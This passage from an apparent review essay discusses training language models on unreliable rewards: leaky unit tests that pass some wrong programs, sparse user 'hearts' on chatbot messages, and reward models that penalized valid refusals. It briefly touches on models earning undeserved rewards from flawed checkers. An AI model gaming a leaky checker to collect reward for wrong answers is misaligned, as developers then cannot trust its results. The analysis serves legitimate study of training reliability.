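Unreliable checkers don't always ruin training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models with weak unit tests that accepted some wrong programs. The wrong programs didn't become dominant in any of the three model families, and in one family their share fell. Nearly half of the undeserved rewards went to programs with real bugs, but the tests still accepted correct programs more often than wrong ones.

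### How much carries over to human praise

The synthesis covers 58 studies of automatic rewards, and Gupta and Joshi mostly leave out models trained to predict human preferences. The scaling argument also applies to people, but most of the other findings depend on features of checkers that people don't have.

Rule-based checkers typically credit around 90% of correct mathematics answers, while users gave a heart to about one in a thousand of Meta's chatbot messages. If each answer in a group of eight good ones had that chance of a heart, more than 99% of such groups would contain only zeros. Group-relative training would therefore learn almost nothing directly from hearts, which is a reason to train a separate model to predict them first, as Meta did. Users also normally see only one answer to each message, so there is no group to compare.

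A developer can also rerun a checker on any answer at any time to find out exactly which formats it rejects, but the owner of a household robot may not remember later why they didn't press the reward button.

The most important difference between checkers and hearts is what a model has to change to avoid a zero. To satisfy a checker, it can often keep the same answer and put it in a box or leave out a symbol. With hearts, the best-rewarded response may differ from the correct one in substance, as when Meta's reward model penalized valid refusals. So the finding that models can learn despite a checker's false negatives offers little reassurance about training on praise.

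An explicit "wrong" from a person is closer to a failed unit test. Few explicit responses in the dog-training studies were mistakes, so most punishments were probably deserved. A learner could give punishments more weight than silence, though NOPO's second rule suggests holding back as a precaution when none of the learner's recent attempts was approved. But NOPO learns from thousands of rejected answers, and a person who had to press "wrong" that often would probably stop using the product.
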